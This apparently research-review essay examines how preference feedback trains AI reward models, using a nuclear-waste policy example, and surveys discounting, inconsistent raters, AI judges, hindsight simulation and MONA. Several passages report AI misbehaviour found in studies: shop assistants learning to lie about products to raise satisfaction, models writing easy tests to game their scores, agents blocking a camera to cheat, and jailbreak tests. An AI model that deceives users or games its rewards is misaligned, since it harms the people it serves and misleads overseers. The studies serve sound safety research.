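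With only Seal and Store to compare, the Borda count is the pooled share in the table. With more options, the order can depend on which ones are included. Suppose three judges out of five rank Seal first, Store second and Recycle third, while the other two rank Store first, Recycle second and Seal third. Seal wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other policies, so its Borda count is 0.6. Store wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with Seal and all of its comparisons with Recycle, so its count is 0.7. The reward model will put Store first, although most judges prefer Seal to Store and the model would have put Seal first without Recycle.

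Comparisons also leave out how much better a judge thinks one option is. In the earlier example, judges chose between saving 10 lives in hospitals (Store) and avoiding a 50 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths in the year 3000 (Seal). Four judges give the future deaths a hundredth of full weight, so they count the expected 500 deaths as 5 and think Store is better by 5 lives. A fifth judge gives them full weight and thinks Seal is better by 490. The reward model is trained on four votes to one for Store, but if we average the judges' valuations, Seal is better by 94 lives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method restricted to comparisons can always recover the order that averaging would give. They don't claim that averaging is always right, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who reads the learned scores as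 average values is mistaken.

They also proved that the two orders agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. Policies with effects at different dates are unlikely to meet this condition. Judges who use different discount rates will give nearly the same weight to a death next year, but the weights they give to a death in 1,000 years may differ by a factor of a million.

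### Evidence from present-day feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in the kind of feedback that developers collect now, using two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), Americans score English prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

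Some of those differences could be reasonable, because similar prompts can differ in how harmful they are. But even when the researchers judged two prompts equivalent, 17 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different technical language.

The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. The researchers measured consistency by comparing the spread of each person's scores within one type of harm with the spread across random sets of that person's scores. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict between harmful and not harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters with a cut-off of 50 points. Compared with panels drawn from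 everyone, panels drawn only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half changed 11.

This is good evidence that selecting raters for consistency changes the result, but weaker evidence that the change is an improvement. A careful rater may give widely varying scores within one type of harm because some prompts are worse than others. Some verdicts are also probably so close that removing raters at random would flip them, and a comparison with random removal would show how many.

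The kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested reliability more directly. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session they made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients, who differed in things like the years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

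The researchers then trained models to predict the choices. They compared the most stable people with those who changed both their answers and the importance they seemed to give to each detail. The error rate for the unstable group was 16 percentage points higher when a separate model was trained on each person, and 5 points higher when one language model was trained on everyone. Some people also relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, which may have been because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Developers would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes that reflect what people care about, but the choices look the same in both cases.

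Neither study asked about the far future. A study that did could have several hundred people choose between policies whose effects arrive after 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 years, with the same numbers of lives and the same stated probabilities at each date. Everyone would answer each question in two wordings, then answer both again a month later. Researchers would then train reward models on different mixes of the wordings and count how often the models' top-ranked policy changed. Collecting more answers about effects 1,000 years away would help if those answers varied between sessions but not between wordings, but it would not help if they were steady within each wording and differed between wordings. If people switched about half the time, as they would if choosing at random, a model could learn little from their answers.

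### Separating values from biases

If developers know which bias affects people's choices, they could try to correct for it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, can take the person's biases into account. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that allows for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. In one example, someone eats out three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A program that treats departures from the best choice as random noise infers that the person prefers donuts. The new program gave a 59 per cent probability that they prefer the café, because their route suggested that they had set out for it and given in to temptation when they passed the donuts. Human judges who saw similar routes also favoured temptation as the explanation.

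The program could infer this because its designers had already described how temptation works. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't supply such a description. A person's behaviour depends on both their goals and how they pursue them, and any goals fit any behaviour if we assume a suitable way of pursuing them. Someone who always votes for Store may care little about the year 3000, or they may care a great deal but have a strong bias towards the present. They could even want the worst outcome but always choose the option least likely to bring it about.

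Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out that last explanation, even though we would normally dismiss it as absurd. A sensible account of someone's values and biases is complicated, and reversing both the goals and the competence adds almost nothing to its length. Some absurd accounts are simpler than the sensible one, such as an account in which the person's only goal is to do exactly what they did. To get any further, developers have to assume something about what counts as a mistake, and they can't learn what to assume by observing behaviour. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Those assumptions help less with nuclear waste than with donuts, because people disagree about whether giving less weight to distant deaths is a mistake.

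Skalse and Abate proved that developers who describe the bias correctly may still be unable to identify a person's goals, because quite different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour. This is true even if the observer has unlimited data and knows the person's discount function, how the person plans and how the environment works. The proof assumes that the person usually picks the option that seems best but sometimes slips, and that the decision problem ends after a limited number of steps.

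We can see how by comparing the gym-goer from the earlier example, whom we'll call Dana, with Eli. Eli likes owning a gym membership and mildly enjoys exercise, but his knee hurts badly the day after he exercises.

| | Buying | Exercising | The day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | −1 | −16 | +30 |
| Eli | +1 | +2 | −6 |

Both discount hyperbolically at the earlier rate, so an outcome one day away counts for half, and neither foresees a change of mind. As before, Dana values her plan to exercise at +1 on the first day, but on the second day exercising is worth −1 to her. Eli plans from the start to buy the membership and go home. He also values his plan at +1, and on the second day exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1 to him. Both buy a membership and go home. Because their values match at each step, they will also slip equally often, so watching them for longer won't help distinguish them.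 Without discounting, exercise has a total value of +14 for Dana and −4 for Eli. An AI assistant meant to serve their undiscounted goals should therefore encourage Dana to exercise but not Eli, yet it can't tell from their behavior which of them would benefit.

Skalse and Abate show that in nearly every environment of this type, any set of goals has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but calls for different actions under exponential discounting at another rate. The exception is when the person's own discounting over the first step already matches that rate. The result also applies to people who discount exponentially, if developers want to use a different rate from theirs. For decisions about the far future, developers might want to learn what people value and then remove their impatience, but the behaviour of impatient people generally doesn't contain enough information to do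 that.

More varied evidence can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. If someone offered Dana and Eli a binding appointment to exercise tomorrow, Dana would accept and Eli would refuse. Economists have also found conditions under which choices reveal both goals and discounting. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) gives such conditions for a model of investors, and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) gives them for people who foresee their own present bias and face a final date. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) finds that discount factors can usually be worked out in principle, given some restrictions on what affects people's choices, but are hard to estimate precisely. Tsubota's method uses changes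 in people's choices over time. Developers can't observe a judge's choices as the year 3000 approaches, so they would have to rely on hypothetical questions, where wording again affects the answers.

### Using weak preferences

Inconsistent answers can still be useful. If a judge forms an opinion on the spot but picks Seal in 75 per cent of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a weak preference for Seal and that training on it can be reasonable. The score gap would be +1.10, and more labels would make the estimate more precise. But a judge who has no view and tends to tick the first box could also pick Seal 75 per cent of the time if the form usually lists it first. Developers therefore need ways to distinguish the two cases.

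Repeating some questions is the cheapest way to deal with inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's questions, with at least 20 others in between, and giving less weight to people whose answers change. On a $5,000 job, repeating 5 per cent would add $250. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on judging robots' actions, already does something similar. It shows participants 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice and gives more weight to people whose answers are steadier.

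However, weighting by consistency gives more influence to people with firm views, whether or not those views are right. Developers can also remove too many weak answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that models were tested only on the "much better" ones. This made the test cleaner, but applying the same rule to training would discard the weak preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues want to keep, which may include most judgments about the far future.

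Developers can also ask each question in several wordings and record which one each judge saw. In the invented example, they would then see 80 per cent and 30 per cent instead of a single 55. Weighting the two wordings equally would stop the result from depending on how many judges happened to see each one, but it wouldn't be neutral, since adding a third wording could move the average again. It seems safer to train only on comparisons where the majority stays the same across wordings.

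A "no view" option would let judges decline to answer. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey results change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". The option wouldn't identify every judge without a view, since hardly anyone used one like it in the experiment on creating populations. Developers would also have to treat "no view" differently from "no preference". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a standard training formula that counts "no preference" as half a vote for each option, which pulls the two scores together. That is right for a judge who thinks Seal and Store are equally good, but if a judge has no idea, it's better to leave the answer out.

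The last repair, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to train the reward model to give each option a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the model learns an average and a variance for each option, and the variance should be high when people score the option very differently in different hidden contexts. They tested this on a dataset in which some comparisons recorded the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which was which. When they trained on each part alone, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for one part and 77 per cent for the other. When they combined the parts, it explained only 53 per cent, which showed that something was missing from the data.

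The ranges also made the reward model safer. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. When the researchers used another version of their method and ranked answers by the bottom of their ranges, the share fell to 13 per cent. Accuracy at recognizing helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

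If scores for Store varied widely, developers would know that the judgments depend on something they haven't recorded, but not whether the cause was the wording, the judges' forecasts or their values. Ranking policies by their lowest scores would itself be a moral choice, because it would favour whichever policy no group strongly dislikes. In the jailbreak test, the researchers knew which answers were harmful, so they could tell that the repair had worked. For policies that affect the year 3000, they could check only whether a repaired reward model ranks the policies the same way with new judges and new wordings.

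## Could AI models supply the judgments instead?

Repeating and rewording questions is expensive when the judges are people. Developers can ask a language model the same question as often as they like, without fatigue affecting its answers. Many already use models as judges, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judging model compares two outputs, usually using a written principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", and picks one. Its picks then train a reward model, as people's picks do in RLHF. Constitutional AI, for example, gets its harmlessness labels this way.

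Developers could have a model compare Seal and Store by giving it the facts about both policies and a principle about future people. They could collect thousands of labels this way in an afternoon. They could also show the model every pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

The models' labels might also be more coherent than people's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The largest models' choices formed a cycle, like the earlier one among Seal, Store and Recycle, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. A single scale of values also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues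 (2026) found that models that write out their reasoning before answering break basic rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, less often than models that answer at once.

### Models and delayed money

Researchers have mostly studied models' time preferences as they studied people's, by offering money. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would choose about half the time, and divided $1,000 by that sum to get the delay's weight. The weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbola, as people's often do, and an exponential fitted them poorly. Hyperbolas tended to fit more capable models better, and exponentials tended to fit them worse. This trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the researchers left out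 the others.

Mazeika and colleagues infer that large models "place considerable weight on future value", which goes further than their data support. A hyperbolic discount curve can be steep or shallow, so finding one doesn't show that a model gives the future much weight. Choices about the next five years also can't show whether the curve continues for a thousand. And sensible answers about money depend partly on interest rates, which have no bearing on how bad a death in the year 3000 would be.

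Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether an instruction could change the time preferences of 12 models. Each model saw eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13 over the eight questions. It then gave the number of the first question at which it would wait. The researchers converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so telling a model to be future-oriented instead of present-oriented could raise its factor by at most 0.33. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that maximum. The other ten didn't, and some, including GPT-4o, discounted more when told to be future-oriented. These models are now old, but the result suggests that developers who give an AI judge a principle about future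 people would have to check that it changes the judge's answers in the right direction.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with 36 layers. They ran it on prompts with different time horizons, copied internal activity from one run into another, and checked whether the model's choice changed. Several such methods pointed to the upper half of the network, especially the part of layer 24 that moves information between words. Using activity at layer 26, a simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term options with 99.2 per cent accuracy. Adding a fixed pattern of activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

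The same researchers also gave models from this family a standard 27-item questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. Qwen3-4B's answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day, compared with 0.013 for people. But when the researchers raised or lowered each later sum until the model switched its choice, the median k was 0.018. A reward 100 days away has a weight of 0.80 at the first rate and 0.36 at the second, so the model looks much more patient than people by the first method and slightly less patient by the second. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

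Other studies have found stranger answers. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries. The models were mostly at the patient end of the range, but four had discount factors above 1, meaning they valued money more the longer they had to wait for it. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer delays, while the larger Qwen3-8B needed more, as expected. *LLM economicus?* (2024) offered earlier models delays of up to 50 years and found their choices over time far more irrational than rational.

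### Rewording questions about the future

No published study seems to have tested whether a model's answers about outcomes centuries away stay the same when the questions are reworded. The closest evidence comes from questions about other subjects or shorter periods.

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their comparisons with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different option labels and question wordings. The models' values for the outcomes remained highly correlated. This is encouraging, but a list that includes both kayaks and asteroids contains many easy comparisons, so the correlation across the whole list could be high even if preferences reversed between options as close as Seal and Store. The rewordings were also mild, changing "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" The wordings most likely to sway a judge on nuclear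 waste would describe the outcome differently, as casks that people abandon or casks that stay guarded.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues came closer to a long-term test. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts about a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. They varied the order and labels of the options, the surrounding story, and the deadline by which the money had to be useful. The deadlines ranged from a month to 50 years, and some prompts had none. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year payment in the prompts without a deadline.

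| Model | Six-month payment listed first | Ten-year payment listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Sonnet chose the ten-year payment 55 per cent of the time overall, which mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option rather than a mild preference for that payment. Mazeika and colleagues noticed similar tendencies and argue that models choose by position when they are indifferent between the options but must pick one. In their data, averaging over both orders turned these answers into a 50–50 split and made each model's choices easier to predict.

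Indifference can't explain all the order effects. With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month payment arrives in time, so it is the right answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nearly always chose it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 almost always chose whichever option came first, so averaging over both orders would make it look indifferent between a payment that arrives in time and one that doesn't. Order also affected some models' answers more at distant deadlines. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in both orders for every pair when the deadline was one year away, but for only 73 per cent of pairs when it was 50 years away. The choice may be harder at 50 years because both payments arrive in time, but the drop in consistency is still a reason to test much longer periods before relying on a model's answers about them.

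The values a model expresses can also depend on the form of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that five small models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in long, open-ended ones. A judge that labels Seal as better might therefore favour Store when it writes a memo to the minister. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models' measured values also change with the character a prompt assigns to them. A prompted mood can change a model's choices too. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel mild fear, it never chose to gamble, however good the odds.

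### Coherent but wrong

A judge that passed all these tests could still have bad values. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan is worth about ten in the United States, although its answer to a direct question may contradict this. Nobody meant to teach it this weighting, and a developer who checked only for coherence would have no reason to reject it.

Mazeika and colleagues found that value rose roughly with the logarithm of quantity for many of the goods they studied. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1,000 lives to 10,000 adds as much value as going from a billion to ten billion. A judge that valued things this way would be coherent but would have much the same trouble with large numbers as the people in the extinction surveys.

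Models may have learned some of these patterns from people. After DeepSeek's model had chosen between the payments of a few cents, the researchers asked how it had reached its answer, and it replied that it had used "a model of common human decision-making". This is weak evidence, because models don't always describe their own workings accurately. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 12 models on classic psychology questions, some about preferences and some about beliefs. On the preference questions, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On the belief questions, newer and larger models were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

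Bini and colleagues suspect that RLHF is partly responsible for the human-like preferences, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, developers who replace human judges with a model trained by RLHF will still get some of the human patterns. Reasoning may weaken these patterns, since the reasoning model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely showed little of people's usual aversion to losses. Models may also pick up human patterns from fiction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, and one of its tests is about whether present needs or future populations should come first.

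The split between preferences and beliefs may not justify using models for forecasts and people for values, because the belief questions had known answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, a long-range question with no known answer. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

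This agreement does not show that the models are right. About 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as the models get larger, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. A panel of 241 models is therefore much less informative than 241 independent judges. Averaging would not remove their shared errors, just as it does not among human forecasters, and developers might mistake the narrow range of answers for certainty. Kauk used a single English prompt, so it is unclear how much the 10 per cent figure depends on the wording.

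### Thousands of wordings

Someone who favours AI judges can answer that a model's inconsistencies are at least easy to measure. A person who reads one question in fifty wordings will notice the repetition, remember earlier answers and probably lose patience, whereas a model can answer each wording with no memory of the others. Even repeating the same prompt and averaging the answers reduces random variation. In Kauk's study, a single answer had a reliability of 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that reruns preserve every difference between models and settings. Averaging five answers raised it to 0.85.

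Rewording can also reveal why a judge is unsure. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) gave moral scenarios to 28 models and found that some were uncertain because of the question's wording, while others were uncertain however it was worded. Developers could write 2,000 versions of the choice between Seal and Store, all with the same costs, deaths and probabilities. If the judge picks Seal in 1,960 of them, its answer hardly depends on the wording. If it picks Seal in only 1,100, the label is too sensitive to wording and developers can leave it out. They could then move the deaths from 10 years ahead to 100 and 1,000 to see how much weight the judge gives to each date. This would be the missing test of far-future answers, and it would be far easier to run on a model than on several hundred people.

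Testing an AI judge on thousands of wordings would make it easy to find answers that change with the wording, but it couldn't show which wording brings out the right answer. If the judge picked Seal 55 per cent of the time, the test would not show what to do with that result, because the share would depend on the mix of wordings, as it does with people. If a model wrote the wordings, its tendencies would determine the mix.

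Developers can also easily make large corrections to a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having one model play Americans with profiles drawn from census data, then trained a smaller model to match the assembly's votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not seen in training. But developers have to choose the target, and in this study the target came from another model.

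A written principle makes that choice explicit. Developers could state that a death in 1,000 years counts the same as a death today, supply a 5 per cent chance of abandonment, and have the judge apply both to every comparison. Ben used those figures and picked Seal, so the judge should too. People would still have to defend the weight and the forecast. But if a historian lowered the chance of abandonment to half a per cent, Store would become the better choice, and the developers could rerun the judge and replace every label. They couldn't update Anna and Ben's original labels this way, because those came without reasons.

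## Can training avoid asking people to foresee the result?

A written principle can specify how much a death in the year 3000 counts, but someone still has to predict how many deaths each policy will cause. Two methods published in 2025 handle this prediction differently. In the first, developers simulate the outcome and show it to the judge before asking for an opinion. In the second, they rely on the judge's foresight and give the AI no credit for anything that happens later. Researchers have tested both only on short tasks such as shopping and coding, so we have to work out how they would apply to nuclear waste.

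### Feedback before the outcome

The value of advice usually depends on what happens after someone follows it. In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice as soon as the conversation ends, so they are partly rating what they expect to happen next. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often prefer unfinished behaviour because they imagine it continuing well.

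Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the AI can influence these expectations. They distinguish two estimates of how much good a conversation will do. Foresight value is the benefit we would expect if we held the beliefs the person has at the end of the conversation. Hindsight value is the benefit a simulator predicts without seeing the conversation.

Training on foresight value can reward an assistant for lying. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The customer leaves with nothing if the assistant admits this, but is happy until the set arrives if the assistant claims that one has 8K, so the training rewards the false claim.

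Liang and colleagues tested this with small language models as shop assistants. The assistant could see a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, who questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and chose which of two conversations they preferred. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for the shop and 11,000 for each of two similar tasks, recommending restaurants and recommending online courses.

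They also gave each decision a utility score. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. In the runs with Llama-2-7B, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and average utility ended at −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement.

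In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), customers who bought something learned whether it met their requirement before they gave feedback. Satisfaction fell to 0.41, but utility rose to +0.18. Utility was still positive, at +0.12, when the researchers used the small assistant model itself as the simulator.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants trained by each method. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

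| | Ordinary RLHF | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is good evidence that early feedback can reward an assistant for raising false hopes, but weaker evidence that simulation can replace foresight, because the later outcome was already in the product table and the simulator had very little to predict.

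### Waiting for the real outcome

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because exposing people to real ones is difficult and raises ethical problems. For everyday advice, developers could ask people to judge it again later, which would also reduce alignment myopia. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE that does this (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026). When someone finishes a chatbot conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping, BITE asks them to rate qualities such as accuracy and trust. If a related email, such as a booking confirmation, later appears in their Gmail, BITE shows them the conversation again and asks whether they would change their ratings.

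Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it 32 times. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

The study included only eight people, so it is more a demonstration than a finding. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email with similar words doesn't prove that someone acted on the advice. Of the five qualities, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and only barely (p = 0.045). Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say they can't fully separate better judgment from hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was obvious all along.

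Asking people later helps only if they have discovered that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. But most of those who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, such as conspiracy theories, still held those beliefs, so they would probably have said they were satisfied if asked later.

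Projects that use real outcomes currently cover days or weeks. *ReLiveGym* (2026), for example, replays weeks of real events to AI agents and can give them a daily record of how their earlier commitments turned out. In principle, developers could keep asking the same judges for as long as the judges live.

For Seal and Store, even that could make the labels worse, because feedback that ends too early favours policies with early benefits and late harms. If Anna's 50 per cent forecast is right and the risk is the same every year, the chance that the casks are still guarded after 50 years is 0.5^(50/1000), or about 97 per cent. A judge who chose Store would almost certainly see that it had saved the country money and hurt nobody, and would rate it highly, even though Seal would still be the better policy by Anna's figures.

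### Simulating the year 3000

Developers could use a simulator to generate a history of the next 1,000 years under each policy, then ask the judge which history is better. The judge would evaluate the outcomes but not have to predict them, so developers could update the simulator and still keep the judge's answers about particular outcomes.

However, nobody could check the simulator's forecasts for the year 3000, because there are no records from then to compare them with. Such checks are possible over short periods. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), researchers simulated the behaviour of 28 people 100 times each and compared the results with records from weeks 2 to 12 of a real trial. For three measures, including whether people wore their Fitbits, an average of 97.7 per cent of the real observations fell within the range that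 held the middle 95 per cent of the simulated ones. But a simulator that matched the next 50 years could still be badly wrong about the following 950.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in a simulator are less harmful than errors in a judge's expectations. The conversation isn't part of the simulator's input, so the AI can't raise its score by giving anyone false hopes. This removes one incentive to deceive, but the AI could still learn to recommend options that turn out better in the simulator than they would in reality. If simulated governments always obey their own laws, for instance, an AI adviser could learn to recommend Store together with a law that requires inspections.

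Rare disasters create a further problem. Each purchase in the shop had one outcome, but a simulator of the casks would produce many histories. If it used Ben's estimate of 5 per cent, people would abandon the casks in one history out of 20. Suppose Ben compares one history of each policy at a time. He picks Store in the 95 per cent of comparisons where it has saved 10 lives in hospitals and harmed nobody, and Seal in the other 5 per cent. A reward model that scores only the advice, as in standard RLHF, would learn to score Store higher than Seal by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Yet Ben picks Seal when he weighs the same probabilities in advance.

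The comparisons again leave out the size of the difference. Developers could avoid this by showing Ben 100 histories of each policy together. Under Store, five of the 100 histories would contain 1,000 deaths each, and those 5,000 deaths outweigh the 1,000 lives saved in hospitals across all 100.

Developers would also have to decide how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping early makes little difference if the simulation is long enough, but the proof assumes exponential discounting. Let γ be the number by which each year of delay multiplies an outcome's weight. The largest error from stopping after N years, as a share of the largest possible difference between two policies, is

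γ^(N+1)

A 100-year simulation could miss up to 5 per cent of that difference at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and up to 79 per cent at Anna's rate of 0.23 per cent. For Ben, who doesn't discount future deaths, the proof sets no limit on the error. Developers therefore need a date weight before they can know how long a simulation has to be, but that weight is one of the things they wanted to learn from the judges.

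Even if a simulator predicted the future perfectly, someone alive today would have to judge how good or bad that future is, and Anna and Ben would still weigh the same deaths differently. The simulator would also have to present those deaths in some form, and a vivid account of one poisoned village might affect judges more than a number in a table.

### Approving one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a method that keeps outcomes out of the feedback. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes an early step that makes it easier to get a high score later in a way its developers would not want.

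Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it:

credit for a step = reward now + discounted later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an opinion:

credit for a step = reward now + overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness

The overseer, which may be a person or another model, estimates how useful each step is without seeing what it leads to. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

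In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program, which the researchers scored with those tests. A second copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole task. One task was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests used isosceles triangles, each test would be correct, but a program that always answered "yes" would pass.

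The rating of the tests counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both get a perfect rating, and the model's programs pass 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training credits thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and easy tests with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits tests only for their rating, so both kinds get 0.1 and the model gains nothing by making its tests easy.

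In ten training runs with each method, models with ordinary training scored higher on their own tests, but models trained with MONA wrote programs that did better on good tests the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same ratings.

The experiment also showed that the overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect, since the ratings ignored coverage, an important part of a test's usefulness. In a simple grid game, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates. Even with large errors, they could get good performance without hacking, although they sometimes had to give the AI credit for rewards a few steps ahead. But in an experiment on loan decisions, the hacking returned when they made approval of a step depend on what happened after it.

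Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA may reduce performance, because an AI won't learn good plans that overseers fail to understand. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't protect against hacks that take a single step. The coding model, for instance, could write a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, which they thought posed limited risks.

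Good approval may also be hard to produce. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the grid game again, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original results, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from a trained model, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, and an agent that can hardly do the task has few chances to cheat. It had 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original, so it may only have needed more training.

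### Approving a thousand-year plan

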